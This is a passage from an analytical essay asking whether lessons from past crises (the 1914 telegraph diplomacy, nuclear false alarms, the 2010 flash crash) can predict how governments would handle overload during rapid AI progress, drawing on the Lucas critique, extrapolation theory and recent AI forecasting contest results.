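| 25% strong, 25% weak, 50% AI-run | 0.25 × 15% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.5 × unknown rate | about 14% to 64% |

The first two rows show why it matters whether the driver affects capacity. Suppose 20% of staffs are strong today, and the AI that causes the heavy load also provides tools that raise that share to 80%. A forecaster who uses the new mix will predict an error rate of 20%. One who uses today's mix will predict 35%, which is 15 points too high even though every historical error rate behind it is correct.

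In the third row, half the staffs are AI-run, a new kind that no historian has observed. The weak and strong staffs together contribute 13.75 percentage points. The AI-run staffs contribute between 0 points, if they never err, and 50, if they always err. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 64%.

Better records of past weak and strong staffs could correct the 13.75, but the range would still be 50 points wide because half the staffs are new. If only a tenth were new and the rest were evenly split between weak and strong, the range would be ten points wide, from about 25% to 35%. Reweighting only changes how much each known error rate counts, so it cannot supply an error rate for a kind of responder that has never existed.

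An extra assumption can narrow the range. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their results describe the worst case, and that more transfers become possible if researchers assume, for instance, that a relationship only ever runs in one direction. In the example, assuming that AI-run staffs do no worse than weak ones would lower the highest possible total to about 34%. But that assumption could be wrong, since AI-run staffs might make new kinds of mistakes.

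Tests of AI-run staffs could also narrow the range for the total, without further study of past crises. If trials showed that these staffs err between 10% and 30% of the time under a heavy load, the total would lie between about 19% and 29%.

### The Lucas critique

The example assumes that weak and strong staffs will keep making mistakes at the same rates as before. The best-known argument against this kind of assumption is Robert Lucas's. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he criticised economists for using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. These relationships result from people's decisions, which are based partly on what they expect. A new policy changes what people expect, so they decide differently and the old relationship no longer holds.

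One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies bring their purchases forward if they expect the credit to end soon, but have no reason to hurry if they expect it to last. Lucas compared a credit that companies believe is permanent with one that the government offers often but always briefly. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, he found that the brief credit had about seven times as much effect as the permanent one on the amount of equipment companies wanted. A credit that was off for five years on average and on for one had about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one. An economist who treated every credit as permanent would therefore badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

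He makes a similar argument about inflation. In his model, sellers produce more when prices rise because they partly mistake a general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods, so inflation and output rise together in the data. But if inflation stays higher permanently, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

The evidence on crises is open to the same criticism. A president who drops a topic from a meeting because of a crisis can usually expect the crisis to end, so the topic can wait. If crises never stopped coming, the president would have to delegate topics, hold more meetings or give some topics up for good. A crisis displaced 0.6 topics from a Council meeting when presidents saw crises as temporary, and that figure could be larger or smaller if crises were permanent.

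Lucas also explains why a good record of short-term forecasting is weak evidence here. Forecasters in his day did well partly because they kept correcting their equations for recent errors, and they rarely used data from before 1947. Their success didn't show that the equations would still hold after a change of policy. Similarly, an analyst might accurately predict how this year's cabinet will handle next month's crisis, but have little idea how a cabinet with AI-run ministries would handle ten at once.

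In Lucas's tax example, the policy changes companies' expectations but not their abilities, so economists can work out what a sensible company would do under the new rule. Lucas thinks they can assess policies well if the rules are stable and people understand them. But AI could change what responders can do, and could replace some of them. Nobody can work out how an AI-run office would behave from the aims and habits of the officials who used to work there. Lucas mentions technological change only in a footnote, where he says that its effects on production probably follow a random walk, meaning that each period adds an unpredictable change to the last. An intelligence explosion would be a much larger and more abrupt change than that description suggests.

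His approach may still work for the human step. Presidents and ministers would want much the same things as before, such as staying in office and avoiding war, so a researcher can at least ask what a person with those aims would do if they faced twenty urgent decisions a day.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, connects the Lucas critique to what Steel calls *structure-altering* interventions, which change the causal relationships people relied on to predict their effects. Trott quotes one of Steel's examples, taken from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But farmers now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers.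 Wages suffered, and landowners had less need for the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies they had used to secure workers for future years.

The village is a closer parallel to AI than the tax credit, because machines there took over people's work and this changed how people dealt with one another. A researcher who visited in the first seasons would have correctly found that irrigation helped the poor, but that finding would have been a bad guide to what came next. Early results from governments that use AI could mislead in the same way if officials later reorganise their work around it.

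### The extrapolator's circle

A past crisis is a good guide to a future one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Judging whether they are seems to require knowing how the future crisis would work, but a researcher who already knew that would not need the past case. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks raised it earlier, when they criticised the use of animal experiments to learn about humans.

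The staff example becomes circular when AI-run staffs appear, because the forecaster then needs to know how often those staffs make bad decisions under a heavy load to complete the calculation. If every government had an AI-run staff, that rate would be the answer, and the historians' error rates for weak and strong staffs would be irrelevant.

Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms stage by stage, which he calls *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first learn how a process works in the case they can study. They don't then need to know the whole process in the target case, because they check it only at the stages where the two cases are likely to differ, or at a late stage that any difference would have to affect.

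His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice, and they could not ethically feed the poison to people to see which animal humans resemble. People exposed to aflatoxins did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rats, the poison also bound to DNA in liver cells and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers found in human cells in the laboratory too. They concluded that the rat was the better model for humans, without following the whole process in a living person.

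A crisis also has stages, in which officials notice an event, report it and prepare options, a leader chooses, and other officials carry out the decision. AI might transform the early stages but leave the choice to the leader. If every decision still has to pass through one person, researchers could concentrate on that person's choice. Evidence that frightened leaders fixate on immediate consequences might still apply, however the options were prepared. But if leaders approve whatever they are given, or let AI systems act without them, researchers would learn little about how decisions get made by studying the leader's choice.

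Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that Steel's method is for showing that one thing affects another, not by how much. Even a successful comparison could therefore support the claim that overload would still harm decisions, but not a figure like 35%.

Reiss thinks the method usually demands too much knowledge. Biological and social mechanisms are hard to learn even in the cases that are easiest to study, and Steel concedes that this is a serious problem in the social sciences. Even with all the papers that survive from July 1914, it is unclear how much stress contributed to the war.

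### Predicting something that has not happened

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, makes a more specific objection. When researchers compared rats with humans, people had already been exposed to aflatoxins and developed cancer, and the researchers wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they did something for the first time, so they have no such data from the target.

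Khosrowi's example is a programme that gives out free insecticide-treated bed nets. Suppose it reduces malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether it would work in another. The nets only help if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before any nets arrive in the new region, no household has a properly hung net, so ordinary statistics from the region can't show whether people would hang them. The officials could hand out nets there and see, but then they would no longer need the study from the first region.

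Comparing the past with an intelligence explosion has the same difficulty, because so far researchers can observe how officials use AI only in ordinary times.

Khosrowi also shows why adjusting for differences in quantity can make a prediction worse. Suppose extra lessons help pupils in one town because they can review what they did in class. In a second town, pupils look down on classmates who take extra lessons, which lowers those classmates' confidence and marks. If more pupils take extra lessons in the second town, a researcher who adjusts for this will raise the prediction when it should be lowered. Briefing papers might work similarly, helping a president who has few of them and harming one who already has too many to read.

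As a partial remedy, Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process and asking people what they would do. Researchers could check whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, and ask villagers whether they would use the nets for fishing. The answers might be unreliable, because people may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead, so Khosrowi recommends using several sources and asking people about others' behaviour as well as their own. For crises, researchers could run exercises in which AI prepares the options, and ask officials which recommendations they would approve without reading. Officials have a reason to say they read everything, so it would be better to ask them about their colleagues.

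Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, argues that predictions don't have to break the circle. On this view, philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when a predictive inference is good, and some of these inferences are deductive. In the example with 80% strong staffs, the answer of 20% follows by arithmetic from the two error rates, the mix of staffs and the premise that the rates stay the same. Anyone who doubts the answer must doubt one of these premises. The premises need separate evidence, but a method of inference is not defective because it doesn't supply that evidence.

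Marcellesi seems to be right about the logic, but a forecaster still needs the evidence. In a later paper, Khosrowi replies to this kind of defence that the evidence for the premises may be extensive enough to answer the question on its own, which would make the original study redundant. Khosrowi treats redundancy as a matter of degree, and suggests asking how much the conclusion would change if the original study's evidence had been different, and how much that evidence adds to our confidence.

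To apply the first test to the staff example, suppose historians had found that weak staffs err 50% of the time instead of 40%. If 80% of future staffs are weak, the forecast rises by eight points. If 25% are weak, it rises by 2.5 points, and if 5% are weak, by half a point. History would gradually become less relevant as the old kinds of staff became rarer, with no obvious point at which a forecaster should stop using it.

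Reiss recommends starting with a hypothesis about the target, rather than with a past case, and asking what evidence would support it. This is partly because transfer combines two uncertain steps. Suppose that the best direct study of a target would give a hypothesis a 70% chance of being true, and that findings from some other setting carry over with 85% reliability. A finding from the other setting would then have to be about 82% reliable to match the direct study, since 0.82 × 0.85 is about 0.70. Nobody can study an intelligence explosion directly, so this comparison counts less against historical evidence about one than against animal experiments when researchers can also study people exposed to the same substance.

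Past cases remain useful in Reiss's approach because they can suggest hypotheses and make them more specific. Researchers found angiosarcoma, a very rare liver tumour, in mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride, and later in exposed people. The tumour is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the link. July 1914 might be useful in a similar way. If leaders in an exercise with AI-assisted staffs saw only their own options shrinking, as leaders did in July 1914, that would be more informative than a general fall in the quality of decisions, which could have many causes.

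Animal experiments have another advantage over historical cases. Every known human carcinogen that researchers have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. Researchers should therefore expect a positive animal result if a substance causes cancer in humans, which is why Reiss counts such a result as evidence. A comparable rule for governments would be roughly that every serious way an AI-assisted government can fail has already occurred in some government without AI. Nobody has established such a rule, and there is no reason to believe it.

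### When an assumption fails

The argument from history is that past governments made worse decisions when overloaded, and future governments will respond as past ones did, so they will make worse decisions too. If AI changes how leaders and offices work, the second premise, the fixed-responder assumption, is false, and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, and there may be other reasons to believe it. For example, the argument that laws and elections keep fixed schedules while technology speeds up does not depend on how Kennedy's advisers behaved.

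The claim that governments will cope because AI will change the responders is also a prediction that needs evidence. In the example where half the staffs are AI-run, a forecaster who expects fewer than 20% of decisions to be bad is assuming that AI-run staffs err less than 12.5% of the time, while one who keeps the historical figure of 35% is assuming that they err 42.5% of the time, slightly more often than weak human staffs. The historical record doesn't support either assumption about AI-run staffs.

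## What happened when earlier technologies changed both crises and responders?

Foreign ministries, missile warning centres and stock exchanges have all taken on new technology while it was changing the crises they had to handle. Their records give some idea of how long institutions take to adjust and what goes wrong in the meantime. They can't supply the missing error rate for an AI-run staff, because historians have no record of one.

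### The telegraph and the embassies

Before the telegraph, an ambassador could wait weeks or months for instructions from home, so he often had to act on his own judgement. Telegrams cut the wait to less than a day. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, concludes that they helped to centralise foreign ministries. He also finds that quicker disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed more quickly. The public had generally formed its opinion long after a crisis was over, but with the telegraph it could do so while ministers were still deciding.

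The telegraph also created a great deal of work for embassies. Steury (2004), a CIA historian who reviewed Nickles's book, describes staff who had to write, encode and encipher each message, then decipher and decode a growing pile of incoming ones. Governments that could send instructions more often did so, and they demanded more reports in return, so demand on the embassies rose along with their capacity. Diplomacy had once left time for other pursuits, but it became more than a full-time job. That spare time probably helps to explain why embassies coped, and an office that already works full days doesn't have it.

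Decisions that an ambassador had once made alone now went to the foreign ministry, which gave ministers more control but also more to decide. But according to Publishers Weekly (2003), Nickles himself concludes that telegraphy did not always cost diplomats their autonomy. Steury goes further, suggesting that the new constraints were "more apparent and annoying than real", since most governments would hesitate to ignore a senior ambassador. Malis and Thrall's evidence fits this view, because more than a century after the telegraph arrived, American embassies still seem to have had more freedom when the White House was busy.

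Diplomats later came to believe that slow communication had given tempers time to cool. Two crises seem to support this view. In 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. No working telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic, so the protests and replies went by ship, and the dispute ended without a war. In July 1870 the King of Prussia, at the spa town of Ems, refused a French demand about the Spanish throne. His minister Otto von Bismarck received a telegram about the exchange, shortened it so that it sounded ruder, and gave it to the press the same day. France declared war within a week. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that, with some luck, the older, slower procedures might still have settled the 1870 dispute.

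The two crises also differed in what the governments wanted. Abraham Lincoln was already fighting a civil war and did not want a second war, whereas Bismarck and a faction at the French court were ready for war. Slow messages could also do harm. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend trade restrictions that Americans bitterly resented. The United States declared war on Britain two days later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic.

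Ministries adapted to the telegraph in small steps. Britain's Foreign Office hired resident clerks in 1859 to handle telegrams that arrived after hours. The US State Department set up a telegraph office in 1866, a few months after the first lasting transatlantic cable began operating. That November, Secretary of State William Seward sent his first enciphered cable to Paris, where the American minister thought it was written more for Congress's benefit than for his. Steury reports that the message cost $19,540.50, three times Seward's annual salary. According to NSA's *Seward's Other Folly*, it began arriving early one morning and was still coming in the next afternoon.

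Some of the delay occurred after a telegram had arrived. Johnston's *The Telegraphic Revolution* describes one that reached Augsburg railway station at 6:40 one morning in April 1859, asking the head of the regional government to meet the King of Bavaria, whose train was due at 7:35. A messenger set off at 6:48, took twenty minutes to cover the 1.6 kilometres to the official's house, and then waited another ten because he could not hand over the message in person. By then, more than half of the 55 minutes had gone. The telephone would later remove the need for a messenger, but the official would still have to read or hear the request and act on it, which is closer to what the human step means.

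Officials' habits changed more slowly than their equipment. On July 13, 1914, Frank Mallett, the American vice-consul general in Budapest, sent warnings of war to Washington by letter because his superiors had told him to save money. Telegraph cables had linked Europe and America for 48 years, but his letter did not arrive until July 27, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Procurement rules might similarly keep governments from using the best AI systems.

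### Did speed cause the failure of 1914?

The telegraph in the July crisis of 1914 is the usual example of a technology that moved too fast for its users. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) describes diplomats who were unprepared for it and ended up following events instead of making policy. Digital Watch's *From the Telegraph to Twitter* quotes the historian Stephen Kern, who blames telegraphy for "crossed messages, delays, sudden surprises, and unpredictable timing".

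By 1914, the Foreign Office had employed clerks to receive telegrams at night for 55 years, so nearly all the diplomats involved must have started their careers with the telegraph already in use. If they were unprepared, half a century of practice had not been enough.

Steury objects instead that speed was not the issue, because Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum to Serbia after Franz Ferdinand's assassination on June 28. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer, describes those weeks. An Austrian envoy secured Germany's unconditional support on July 5 and 6. On July 7, ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with an ultimatum that Serbia would have to refuse. They then waited, partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest and partly because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit the Tsar in St Petersburg.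 Vienna did not want the two allies to discuss the ultimatum face to face. Its envoy delivered the text at 6 p.m. on July 23, when Poincaré was leaving for home by sea, and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Poincaré did not reach France until July 29.

So Austria-Hungary had 25 days to plan, while the governments from which it had hidden its plans had 12 days between the ultimatum and Britain's declaration of war on August 4. Russia's ministers decided on July 24 to ask Austria-Hungary to extend the deadline, and two days later Russia began preparing for war. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed a conference, but Germany gave the idea half-hearted support and Austria-Hungary did not take it up.

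Steury's objection works well against the claim that speed caused the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Vienna had told its envoy to break off relations however the Serbs answered, so a longer deadline would have made no difference. The objection works less well against the same claim about the wider war. His three weeks fall before most of the great powers could respond, and the surge in messages that Holsti measured came afterwards. With more time, Grey might have got his conference, or the German chancellor might have restrained Vienna. But Vienna chose the deadline for its own reasons, and the telegraph would have carried an offer of mediation just as quickly.

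The crossed messages Kern describes were real but may not have mattered much. In Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, the Tsar appeals to the Kaiser at 1 a.m. on July 29 to restrain his allies, and the Kaiser writes to the Tsar at 1:45 a.m., before the appeal has reached him. Austria-Hungary had declared war the day before, after weeks of preparation, so 45 minutes of confusion between the Tsar and the Kaiser cannot explain its decision.

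In 1914, speed seems to have mattered mostly as an advantage one side could use against another. Austria-Hungary's leaders took their time deliberating in private, then gave their opponents very little time to respond, and they chose a moment when French leaders were hard to consult. A government with much faster staff than its rivals could do the same.

### Nuclear missiles and the hotline

Nuclear missiles cut the time leaders had to respond to an attack years before communication between those leaders sped up. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Such a missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States, while a bomber takes many hours. Yet in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev still took hours to arrive.

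The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, almost eight months after the missile crisis, and had the line working only ten weeks later. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite links and in 1984 to add fax machines.

A faster link lets leaders talk sooner, but it doesn't lengthen the warning of an attack. George thinks short warning matters because people often cope badly with a shock at first and then recover. When President Truman learned that China had entered the Korean War, he impulsively blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with the crisis. A president with half an hour's warning might have to decide before recovering. George was writing in 1986, 23 years after the hotline opened. More accurate missiles based closer to their targets were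 reducing warning time again, and analysts in both countries were becoming more worried about an accidental war.

George thinks the superpowers avoided war mainly because both feared a nuclear one. He also thinks that, over forty years, they learned some basic rules of prudence for managing their rivalry. This learning counts as adjustment, but it took most of two generations of leaders, and the weapons kept changing during that time.

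### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Short warning times made governments depend on computers to detect an attack, and the computers produced false alarms. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way.

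The missile warning was false because a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The network then worked as designed. It automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to *False Alarm*, a memo to President Carter.

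Fairly calm relations with Moscow helped people to doubt the warning, as did American radars, which showed no sign of missiles. The radars would also have been there in a worse year, but the calm was luck. If the same tape had run during the Cuban missile crisis, officers would have had much more reason to believe it. Overlapping crises could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even if they did not make one more likely.

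Seven months later, a faulty component caused three more false warnings in two weeks. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, the first, on May 28, lasted six seconds and staff recognised it at once. The second, on June 3, lasted about 30 minutes. Technicians then changed the software to detect the error if it recurred, but when it did on June 6, the new software did not immediately catch it.

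People adapted faster than the software. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines on June 6, but that officials did not escalate the warning to the kind of emergency conference call they had held three days earlier. However, officers who have learned to expect false alarms may be slow to believe a true one. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman had complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

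The faults were partly foreseeable. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new computers and recommended replacing the main systems. The Air Force accepted the system anyway in September 1979, two months before the training tape incident. In 1981 the GAO reported changes that should keep test data out of the live system and check outgoing messages for errors. Its later testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said that false events had not stopped. NORAD's central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

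Computers could be overloaded too. The Press's *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981) reported auditors' finding that Wimmex, a military command network, had repeatedly failed in conventional crises because that was when "data and information traffic is at its peak". The auditors gave few details, so it's unclear how much harm this did. Still, a network can have too little capacity for a crisis, and tests in quiet months will not reveal the problem.

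### The crash of May 6, 2010

The trading crash of May 2010 unfolded much faster than any diplomatic crisis. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that autumn. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains the findings and how the SEC's staff reached them.

The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts through a computer program that set no limit on price or time. Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell more than 5% in minutes.

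Then a safeguard paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, had built the pause into its system before the crash. According to *The Flash Crash*, a later academic study, traders can submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place, and the market reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each day. The E-Mini reopened at about 1,056 points and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

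Five seconds was too short for a meeting, but people had already decided what to do when they wrote the rule. Writing rules in advance is an important way for responders to adapt to events that are too fast for them, though the rules have to fit a crisis their writers have not yet seen. This rule seemed to fit, since the recovery followed it immediately, but buyers might have come back anyway, and a single episode can't rule that out.

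The pause looks more useful when compared with what happened to individual shares, whose prices fell after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Hundreds of shares and funds briefly traded at a penny or less. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. Many trading firms had their own pauses, but at different times and under different rules. The New York Stock Exchange also restricted trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. A pause protected the market when it applied to everyone at once, but scattered pauses removed buyers while sellers were still active.

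When Berman's staff interviewed the firms that had withdrawn, the firms said that prices were moving too fast and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Some had also hit limits on risk or losses. The staff had expected to hear about technical rules. The firms' doubt about their data resembles the problem at NORAD, where officers had to decide whether to trust a screen. The traders could protect themselves by stopping, but when many stopped together they made the fall worse. Berman found that 17 high-frequency firms, which use computers to trade at great speed, had not directly caused the selling, though they did sell as prices fell.

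The regulators worked far more slowly than the market. A dedicated team spent from June to mid-August collecting and matching the share data, and at the busiest point staff held three or four long interviews a day. But the regulators acted before they had a full explanation. The SEC's chairman told Congress on May 20 that the agency was already designing limits for individual shares with the exchanges. The SEC approved the first version on June 10, 35 days after the crash (Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010*, 2010). If a share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. The rule covered companies in the S&P 500 at first and about a thousand large companies from September.

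Over the next few months the rule stopped trading in about a dozen shares, and regulators used these small incidents to find its weaknesses. On May 31, 2012, the SEC approved a replacement that gives each share a band of permitted prices. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and reopens with an auction (Moise, 2023). A brief shortage of buyers can therefore correct itself before trading stops, while a real change in value leads to the longer pause.

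Exchanges already had trading limits to build on. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) traces price limits on futures to the crash of October 1987. Rules that halt the whole stock market date from the same period, but they were not triggered on May 6, 2010. Regulators later tightened these rules, which halted trading four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

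Regulators were slowest to act on a single record of all orders and trades, which would help them understand a crash. The SEC proposed the record in May 2010 but didn't approve the plan to build it until November 2016. Berman said that with such a record in place, he could have given his speech months earlier.

### How long adjustment took

| Technology | Change in crises | Change in responders | Which came first | Time to adjust |
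|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Demands and news arrived within a day | More work for embassies, more control by ministries | Both together, since crises sped up when officials used it | Decades, with old habits surviving in 1914 |
| Missiles | Warning fell from hours to about half an hour | Hotline and rules of prudence | Crises | Six years from the first test to the hotline, decades for the rules |
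| Warning computers | False alarms that looked like attacks | Error checks, separate testing, practised staff | Responders, whose new tools caused the alarms | Days for staff, more than five years for equipment |
| Automated trading | Crashes within minutes | Automatic pauses that apply to everyone | Faster trading, though one exchange already had a pause | 35 days for a first rule, two years for a better one |

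Given these cases, the simple diagram of crises needs another arrow, from the responders back to the number of crises. Bismarck's edited telegram, NORAD's training tape and the traders' withdrawal all came from people or machines whose job included noticing or handling trouble. A forecaster who raises capacity but leaves demand unchanged may therefore be too optimistic, because faster responders can create some of the extra work they were meant to absorb.

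The table doesn't support a single rate of adjustment, because the same institution faced both easy and hard repairs. The hotline took ten weeks to install, but negotiation and waiting took eight months. The first trading pause needed 35 days, perhaps because one regulator could approve it and an error would lose money rather than lives. NORAD's power supply took years, although nobody objected to it on principle. AI could plausibly shorten the technical work in all of these cases, but it is less clear that it could get Washington and Moscow to agree sooner.

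Whether responders adjust quickly enough depends on when the next crisis comes. Leaders first needed the hotline 55 months after the Cuban missile crisis, when it had been working for almost four years. If crises had come ten times as fast and the two governments had still needed ten months to agree on the link and build it, the next crisis would have arrived after five and a half months, before the hotline was ready. Conditions were more favourable for the trading rules, because a dozen minor halts gave regulators practice before anything worse happened. An intelligence explosion might also offer many small failures to learn from, but they would be less useful if each involved a different technology.

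The cases available to study are also biased toward those that people survived. If officials had acted on the 1979 warning, there might be no historians left to study how well they adjusted. The nuclear record shows that these responders avoided catastrophe, but not how likely they were to do so.

The largest difference from AI is that each of these machines could do only a narrow set of tasks. A telegraph carried words that people had written, and NORAD's computers turned data into one kind of warning. Trading programs did act without human approval, but they could only buy and sell. None of these technologies could advise a president on a blockade and redesign the warning system on the same day. AI that could do such things might shorten the years of adjustment, which is the best reason to think these cases are too pessimistic a guide.

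The same breadth could remove a protection people relied on in 1979. The radar crews' reports did not depend on the training tape, so they could contradict it. If one AI system interpreted the sensor data, summarised the radar reports and drafted the president's options, the same mistake could appear in all three, and officials would need another way to notice it.

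## How does AI change the advice leaders receive?

Past leaders got bad advice because some advisers had more to read than they could manage, some could see only one way forward, and others knew the truth but it never reached the leader. AI could help a great deal with the workload, but it may not make anyone more candid.

### Where AI could help an adviser

AI would most clearly help leaders by reducing the number of warnings that go unread. George reported that fast-moving crises can bring in more information than an organisation can absorb, and a language model can summarise thousands of cables in the time an official takes to read a few dozen. Faster reading would have done little for Nehru, because his defence advisers' doubts about his border outposts did not reach him effectively. An AI system could have passed those doubts on only with access to the ministry's papers, and a government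 whose departments don't share information may well keep their AI systems separate too.

A forecaster with no stake in Nehru's policy might have put the risk of Chinese retaliation at, say, 30%. A leader may find a number like that harder to overlook than a doubt raised in a long memo.

AI could also suggest more options. In July 1914, an AI planner might have needed only hours to draft the eastern deployment that Moltke said could not be improvised, including the train timetables. But officers who had rehearsed a different plan would still have had to carry it out.

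Finally, an AI adviser could argue against the plan a leader favours, a common remedy for groupthink. President Johnson's circle had a regular dissenter, Under Secretary of State George Ball, who argued for years against escalation in Vietnam but did not stop it. He may have failed partly because people discount criticism from someone whose role is to criticise. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a group member who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one assigned to disagree. An AI system told to attack a plan has also been assigned to disagree, and everyone in the room knows it. However, it has no career to protect, and it can raise the same objection at every meeting without getting tired.

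### AI and the best human forecasters

Of these tasks, researchers have measured forecasting best. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, for people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the cup that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. A year earlier, the British company ManticAI made the news by finishing eighth (Booth, 2025, *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*). Entrants in that earlier contest had to forecast 60 events, such as whether Kemi Badenoch would lose the leadership of the Conservative Party.

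*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, but people were second and third. Luck affects the order because there are so few questions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the spring round, both teams answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares.

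The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened if the professionals had given it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
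| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the four rounds before 2026 and in neither of the two rounds since. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer.

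The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another benchmark called ForecastBench, reported a similar result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and that of the best specialised AI systems as 68.8. Ordinary people score 62.8. Someone who is always certain and always right would score 100, and someone who answers 50% to everything would score 50, so superforecasters and AI systems are both closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones now, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

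*Not So Fast* is a sceptical reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts. In its work for clients, the company has not found language models to be as good as its superforecasters, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that AI systems that rely on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does, which would be a serious fault in a crisis. Its other evidence is that professional forecasters had large leads in Metaculus's contests, but this describes 2024 and 2025 better than 2026.

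Even if AI only matched professional forecasters in accuracy, it would add a lot of forecasting capacity. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In Metaculus's spring contest, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. If the Cuban missile crisis had lasted 31 hours, forecasts that took three days would have arrived after it was over.

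### Why a good forecaster may be a poor adviser

Forecasting contest questions come with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, but Kennedy's advisers had to work out which questions to ask. Most of the important ones were about what would happen if he took a particular action. Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute told Alexander they thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. They are working on a better measure.

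An accurate answer to a conditional question can also mislead a leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet missiles in Cuba are equally likely to be ready or not ready to fire. An air strike has a 40% chance of leading to war if they are ready and 20% if they are not. A quarantine has a 30% chance if they are ready and 10% if they are not. In both situations, the strike is 10 percentage points more likely than the quarantine to lead to war.

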